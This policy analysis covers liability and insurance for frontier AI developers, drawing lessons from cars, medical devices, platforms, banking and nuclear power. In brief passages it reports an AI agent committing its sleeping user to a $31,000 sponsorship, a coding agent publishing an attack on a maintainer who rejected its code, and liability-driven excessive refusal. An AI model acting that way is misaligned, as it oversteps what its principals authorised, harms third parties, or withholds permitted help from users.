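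Supporters of strict liability say that outsiders cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The Future of Life Institute makes this case for its model bill, which would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It compares building these systems to blasting and other extremely dangerous activities for which US law already imposes strict liability. A bipartisan group of senators supporting the Hawley-Murphy approach also argued that civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

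According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate negotiators' bill would create a duty of care, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The effect on lawsuits would depend on what counts as a state AI law. If the term covers only statutes written for AI, a family could still sue for negligence. If a court read it to include lawsuits over the design of an AI system, preemption would bar many of the claims that Bessent wants companies to face, as *Riegel* did for makers of fully reviewed medical devices.

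Other drafts leave more to the states. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states provide stronger protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that the Trump America AI Act would override certain state AI rules but might leave substantial room for general consumer protection laws. Attorneys general have an interest in preserving those laws, and 36 of them wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

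### What insurers cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude injuries and other losses arising from generative AI. A shop with such a clause in its policy would have to pay the claim itself if its chatbot's advice injured a customer. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI. In late 2025, insurers including W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet.

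Insurers' main fear is that many customers will make claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims, costing $10m. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model, one bad update could affect them all and cost $1bn. If that update has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the expected cost is still $10m, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the $1bn loss.

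Some specialists do sell cover for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. In Shavell's model, insurance improves safety when the insurer can check for precautions in this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has not published a long enough claims record to show whether its tests reduce losses.

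Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, and the companies that train the models face much larger potential losses. OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for AI risks, according to press reports in October 2025, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. It had also reportedly considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a single copyright case brought by authors.

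## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers can cause harm in more ways than a car maker or a bank can. A chatbot may hurt the teenager who talks to it, and a clinic's AI tool may hurt the clinic's patients. Criminals may use a model to rob strangers, and a model that nobody can control might one day shut down a power grid. The findings from older industries depended on who controlled the risk, whether the victims were customers, whether they could prove the cause, whether the firm could pay, and whether a court could judge the design, all of which vary widely among AI harms.

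| | Ordinary harm to a user | Harm through a business that builds on the model | Misuse by a third party | Mass catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk | Developer, and the user to some extent | Developer and business | The wrongdoer, though the developer can refuse, detect and block | Mainly the developer, perhaps with a wrongdoer |
| Are victims the developer's customers? | Yes | Usually not | No | Mostly not |
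| Can victims prove the cause? | Often, from saved conversations | Sometimes, if both companies kept records | Less often, because criminals combine several tools | Perhaps not |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not for the largest harms |
| Can a court judge the design? | Yes for separate safeguards, hardly for training | The same, with two companies' designs to judge | Only roughly | No, because there are no similar accidents to compare |

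### Testing the findings

Car makers added precautions after losing lawsuits, as Ford did with its transmission, although regulators and the press were often pushing for changes too. This finding carries over in part to frontier AI developers. Jurors could compare the Pinto's fuel tank with a set of changes costing $15.30 a car, and they could judge a chatbot's age check in the same way. But they would struggle to decide whether another million training examples would have prevented one harmful reply in a conversation lasting months.

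Device makers launched about 40% fewer products while they faced mass litigation, and more of their patents concerned safety. This drop in launches probably does not carry over to AI developers, who release new models several times a year and would lose customers if they stopped. Chatbot companies also changed their products within weeks of the first lawsuits. Developers could still respond with more safety research, because safer methods reduce future damages, but nobody has measured whether they do.

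Studies of accident rates found little clear benefit from liability, and Polinsky and Shavell argue that informed buyers and regulators already keep many popular products safe. Their argument does not carry over to consumer AI. A parent cannot look up how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, and no US agency has to approve a model before release, the way the FDA has to approve the riskiest medical devices. The argument applies better to large companies, because they can test a model before they buy it.

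Pilots took more care after Congress cut off aircraft makers' liability for old planes, and accidents fell by more than a tenth. That finding carries over only weakly to AI, because pilots control their planes and can die in crashes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos forum and then went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. A more careful user might have set a spending limit, but the agent chose how to carry out the request.

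Online platforms that were immune from liability spent money on problems that users, advertisers and journalists noticed, and did less for people who lost money to scams. This finding carries over to AI developers because it depends only on who bears the loss. Developers have no comparable immunity, but third parties harmed by a model can still rarely make them pay. Developers are therefore likely to work harder to prevent embarrassing replies than to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

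When lawmakers cut back immunity, platforms complied with specific duties and closed services that were subject to vague ones. This finding also carries over to AI developers, who can close a service or instruct a model to refuse whole subjects. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chats for minors. Excessive refusal is the equivalent of a platform deleting lawful posts. A patient who gets no answer to a reasonable question about a drug is unlikely to sue, so liability that covers only bad answers pushes developers to make their models refuse too much.

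Banks that had to refund fraud losses had a reason to prevent fraud. British banks bought security equipment partly to win disputes with customers. Both findings carry over because an AI developer, like a bank, holds most of the evidence. Yao proposes that courts use the log of an AI agent's steps to find where it departed from its instructions. If courts believe developers' logs as readily as British courts believed the banks, a developer may spend money on logs that protect it in court. American courts avoided this problem with banks by making the bank prove its case.

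Car engineers complained that lawsuits discouraged candid memos, and mock jurors in Viscusi's research punished companies for writing down cost-benefit comparisons. This pressure against candid records partly carries over to frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, so they cannot stop writing altogether. But they can still write vaguely, and their engineers may avoid recording which risks the company decided to accept.

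### Ordinary harm to users

The older evidence from cars, software and online platforms applies best to small, frequent accidents. The developer can pay damages, records of conversations with the AI often survive, and plaintiffs can point to a missing safeguard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees little need for compulsory insurance against these accidents because customers and ordinary lawsuits already put pressure on the developer.

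That reasoning is weaker for the users in the best-known lawsuits. A 14-year-old attached to a chatbot is not comparing products, and a person with delusions may prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. Liability gives developers a reason to protect these users that informed buyers cannot provide. Developers will probably add visible safeguards, such as parental controls and crisis messages, because lawyers can show these to a jury.

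### Harm through a business that builds on the model

Many people meet a model through another company's product, so lawmakers have to decide which company pays. In October 2026, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. The developer chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then adds training of its own and competes for customers. Mistakes, such as wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost an agency

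a + b / N^β

for each unit it sells, where a covers production and the accidents that no training can prevent, b is the cost that training can reduce, N is the amount of useful safety data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. The developer's data counts for less than the agency's own because it is less specific to travel.

Even if only the agencies pay for mistakes, the developer gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it has to share that gain with the agencies. Suppose ten agencies each lose $100,000 a year to mistakes, and better training would halve that, for a total gain of $500,000. If bargaining splits the gain equally between the developer and the agencies, the developer receives $250,000, so it will not do the training if it costs $400,000.

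Suppose a new law makes the developer pay 40% of the losses. Each agency saves $40,000, and the developer raises its fee by the same amount. Better training would still be worth $25,000 per agency to the developer, with $20,000 from lower damages and $5,000 from higher fees. Tsoy finds the same in the full model, where dividing an existing liability differently changes the fees but not safety spending or profits.

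Liability for losses that neither company used to pay has two opposing effects. It gives both companies a stronger reason to prevent the accidents that training can reduce. It also makes the product less profitable, so there is less business to justify safety spending. Safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the newly covered accidents, but may fall otherwise.

The model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that every company can pay what it owes. If a large claim would bankrupt a small agency, moving liability to the developer does more than raise the developer's fee, because victims receive compensation they would otherwise have gone without. This is the strongest reason to worry about contracts that push liability onto small firms. A developer also needs to charge a fee to pass on the cost of liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company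 in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American AI model. The original developer's responsibility is legally unsettled, and the developer has no fee to raise.

DuPont stopped selling to implant makers instead of raising its price because it earned too little from them to cover the expected lawsuits and could do little to make the implants safer. By contrast, selling access is a main business for many AI developers, and one improvement to a model can reduce accidents for every customer.

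The DuPont finding therefore carries over in part. Developers are unlikely to abandon business customers in general, but they may drop small customers whose uses are dangerous. A start-up with a diagnostic tool might pay $200,000 a year for access and expose the developer to $1m in expected claims. The developer could refuse medical uses in its terms, and patients would lose the tool, just as they lost access to new implants. The 1998 law that protected suppliers of implant materials would be a poor model for a remedy, because it covered suppliers that took no part in designing the product, whereas an AI developer shapes much of what the finished product does.

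### Misuse by third parties

The evidence from platforms and payments fits criminal misuse of AI models better than the evidence from cars, because the developer did not choose the harm but can often make it harder to cause. A rule that made AI developers liable only for misuse they knew about would discourage them from monitoring accounts, just as FOSTA gave platforms a reason to know less. A duty to monitor with reasonable care would avoid this problem, though courts would have to decide how much monitoring was enough.

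Britain's refund rule for payment scams moved the losses to banks, but some of the fraud shifted to payments abroad. AI misuse could move even more easily. If one developer blocks criminals, they can download another model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they do. Liability on developers that host their models may therefore reduce misuse of those models by more than it reduces crime.

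Insurance is also less useful here because, as Trout notes, insurers struggle with harm that people cause on purpose. Kidnappers, for instance, may prefer victims whose insurance will pay a ransom.

Some cases fall between accident and misuse. Yao describes a coding agent that published a post attacking a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post before publication. Yao would judge agents partly by whether they check before taking a step that nobody authorised. Juries are well suited to judging this, because a confirmation message takes little effort to add and is easy to understand.

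### A harm larger than the developer's assets

Historical evidence on large disasters is thin, so theoretical models matter more. The earlier worked example had a firm with $40m that could cause a $100m accident. Suppose instead that a developer with $100bn has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1tn catastrophe, and that a $3bn precaution would cut that chance to 0.4%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $6bn, so society would gain from it.

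Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the developer's expected loss by only 0.6% of its $100bn in assets, or $0.6bn, so the developer would skip it. Accurate negligence led the firm with $40m to take the precaution, but it would not work here. A careless developer expects to lose 1% of $100bn, or $1bn, which is less than the precaution's $3bn cost. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer had $300bn in assets under negligence or $500bn under strict liability. The judgment-proof problem therefore carries over, and at this scale neither rule leads the developer to take the precaution.

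In the magazine Noema, law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two.

Which developers could pay a judgment depends on its size. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company. In 2025 Trout thought that a judgment of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta but could bankrupt many of the start-ups. The largest start-ups have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 showed $17bn in revenue for one quarter, but also an operating loss and about $895bn in future spending commitments.

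### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of large plants to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, then $60m. The government promised up to $500m more, and the law capped total liability at $560m.

The operator's cover also paid if someone else was at fault, such as the company that made a faulty pump, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Suppliers therefore had no reason to leave the industry the way DuPont left implants. Many other countries channel liability more directly, by making the operator the only party that victims can sue. Congress later required companies in a serious accident to give up the defence that they had not been at fault. In 1975 it began to replace the government's promise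 with a charge that every reactor operator would pay after an accident at any plant. Insurance and these charges would now provide about $16bn.

Nobody has measured what the Act did for safety. It covered every commercial plant, and federal regulators licensed and inspected the same plants, so there is no comparison group. The insurers did behave somewhat like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory cover, employs engineers who inspect plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find.

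The timing suggests that insurance does not deserve most of the credit. Operators had been required to carry insurance for 22 years, and had been liable for one another's accidents for four, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Trout observes that they created an effective body to regulate themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after that accident. An insurer that the operators jointly own now requires its members to belong to the institute. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. A shared fear of losing public support led the operators to regulate themselves, and insurance later helped to enforce the system.

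*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The parallel is also weaker because insurers have no model of how an AI system might escape control that is comparable to nuclear engineers' models of how a reactor core overheats.

### When insurers reduce risk

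*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers strictly and solely liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure against such accidents. Bankruptcy already limits what developers can lose, so a cap well above a developer's assets would put more money at stake than before if the developer had to insure up to it. Trout suggested that raising the cap far above $200bn would not make developers more careful.

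The 2025 article examines when insurance makes firms safer even though it leaves them with less to lose. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, but says the company did not pay for the research.

| Condition for insurers to reduce risk | Reason | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are rare and large, and victims are outsiders | Customers put little pressure on the firm | Met for catastrophes |
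| A few large firms buy the cover | Inspecting each firm is worth the expense | Met |
| Liability is clear and strict | Preventing harm pays better than arguing about fault | Not met |
| The insurer specialises, and ideally its policyholders own it | It knows the industry, and its owners gain from fewer losses | Not met |
| The insurer has few competitors | Rivals cannot profit from its safety research | Not met |

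The best evidence that compulsory cover can work comes from the oil and gas industry. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for small companies to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Their environmental record improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. But Texas had thousands of wells and a long history of spills from which to judge the risk, and frontier AI has no comparable record.

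Insurance can also fail. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff point out that insurers covering hacking have struggled to tell safe companies from unsafe ones and have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. Insurers have also suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not thought of, such as the September 11 attacks.

Trout's preferred law would therefore require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover and could not insure through its own subsidiary, as large companies often do. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to offer much more than $500m, so developers would have to set up an insurer that they own together, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the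 coverage limit for smaller policies. At 10%, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year.

The price signal from such a policy would be weak. In the trillion-dollar example, the $3bn precaution would save an insurer with $2bn at stake only $12m a year. The insurer would demand cheap precautions, but not that one. Trout's case rests on other failings, such as a race that leaves managers little time for rare dangers, safety research that competitors can copy, and overconfident founders. An insurer could correct these by employing people whose only job is to think about catastrophes. In the 2025 article, Trout is surprised to conclude that the judgment-proof problem matters less than these failings.

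### Strict liability with insurance or punitive damages

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which US law makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The version Weil presented at Harvard in February 2026 adds punitive damages for uninsurable risks and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

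The strongest argument for strict liability is that courts do not have to judge how a company trained a model. The developer, which knows most about its own precautions, has to decide which are worth taking. Strict liability also gives it a reason to withhold a model whose remaining risk exceeds its value, which negligence would not. The approach relies on the finding that whoever bears a loss tries to prevent it. The best evidence for this comes from payment fraud.

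In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers in advance for harm beyond their assets, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. Suppose the developer with $100bn also faces a 10% chance each year of a $100m accident that could have been far worse. The catastrophe has a 1% chance each year and would leave $900bn unpaid, an expected $9bn a year. To recover that through accidents that happen one year in ten, courts would have to award $90bn in punitive damages each time. If the precaution cut the chance of both events by the same proportion, it would save the developer $5.4bn a year in expected punitive damages on top of the original $0.6bn, so the developer would buy it.

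The developer could also spend $1bn preventing the small accidents while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely each kind of accident is linked to the catastrophic risk. A court would then have to estimate that link and the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

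Past cases give little reason to expect courts to uphold such awards. The judge in the Pinto case cut $125m in punitive damages to $3.5m. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 900 times the compensation. Strict liability without punitive damages is more realistic, but it is weakest against catastrophes, which it is partly meant to prevent.

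### Negligence with regulatory standards

Under this approach, a regulator sets minimum precautions, and courts hold developers liable when they fall short of reasonable care. In the trillion-dollar example, an order to take the $3bn precaution works regardless of how much the developer owns. Ordinary lawsuits then cover harms the regulator did not foresee. This is close to the combination Lam recommends in a model of software. The approach relies on the car industry's experience, where federal rules put air bags in new cars after market demand had failed to, and foreign rules led to safer window switches.

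Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until AI regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers imposing risks on others. The two positions differ most on who is more likely to find the right precautions. A regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, and most of the expertise is inside the companies.

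Negligence liability is also weak if courts measure reasonable care by what the industry already does. Trout points out that all the companies, and an insurer that covered all of them, would then benefit from keeping industry standards low. Negligence liability would then bring the worst developer up to the average level of safety without raising the average.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rely on general law about harm, contracts and fraud instead of most of the new rules. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot predict technology, that large companies shape the rules meant to govern them, and that such rules quickly go out of date. The history of crash protection supports part of this, since judges in *Larsen* adapted ordinary negligence to a new problem without a statute. But courts can move slowly, and federal appeals courts still disagreed about one state's law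 13 years later. An AI developer may replace its models many times in that period.

### A conditional safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-supervised private organisations certify developers that choose to meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball describes tort law as America's default way of governing frontier AI, with courts in different states settling the details case by case. Under this safe harbour, developers would know in advance what they had to do, as Hoenig and Babcock wanted for car makers.

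The proposal for a safe harbour relies on the record of online platforms. Copyright law gave platforms a list of conditions for avoiding liability, and they did not close services as they did after FOSTA. A safe harbour could also protect a developer that looks for misuse and finds it, so that monitoring does not increase its liability as screening did under *Stratton Oakmont*.

A weakness of the copyright safe harbour is that platforms can meet its conditions without searching for infringing files. YouTube built Content ID while its own protection was in doubt, and firmer protection might have removed one reason to build it. Any list of AI precautions would also need constant revision, and developers could choose the least demanding certifier.

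Ball's version works best for misuse where a certifier can check the precautions, such as screening customers who ask for help with dangerous biology. It works worst where the victims are third parties and the listed precautions are not enough. If a certified developer's model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, the patients could sue only the criminal, who would probably have no money.
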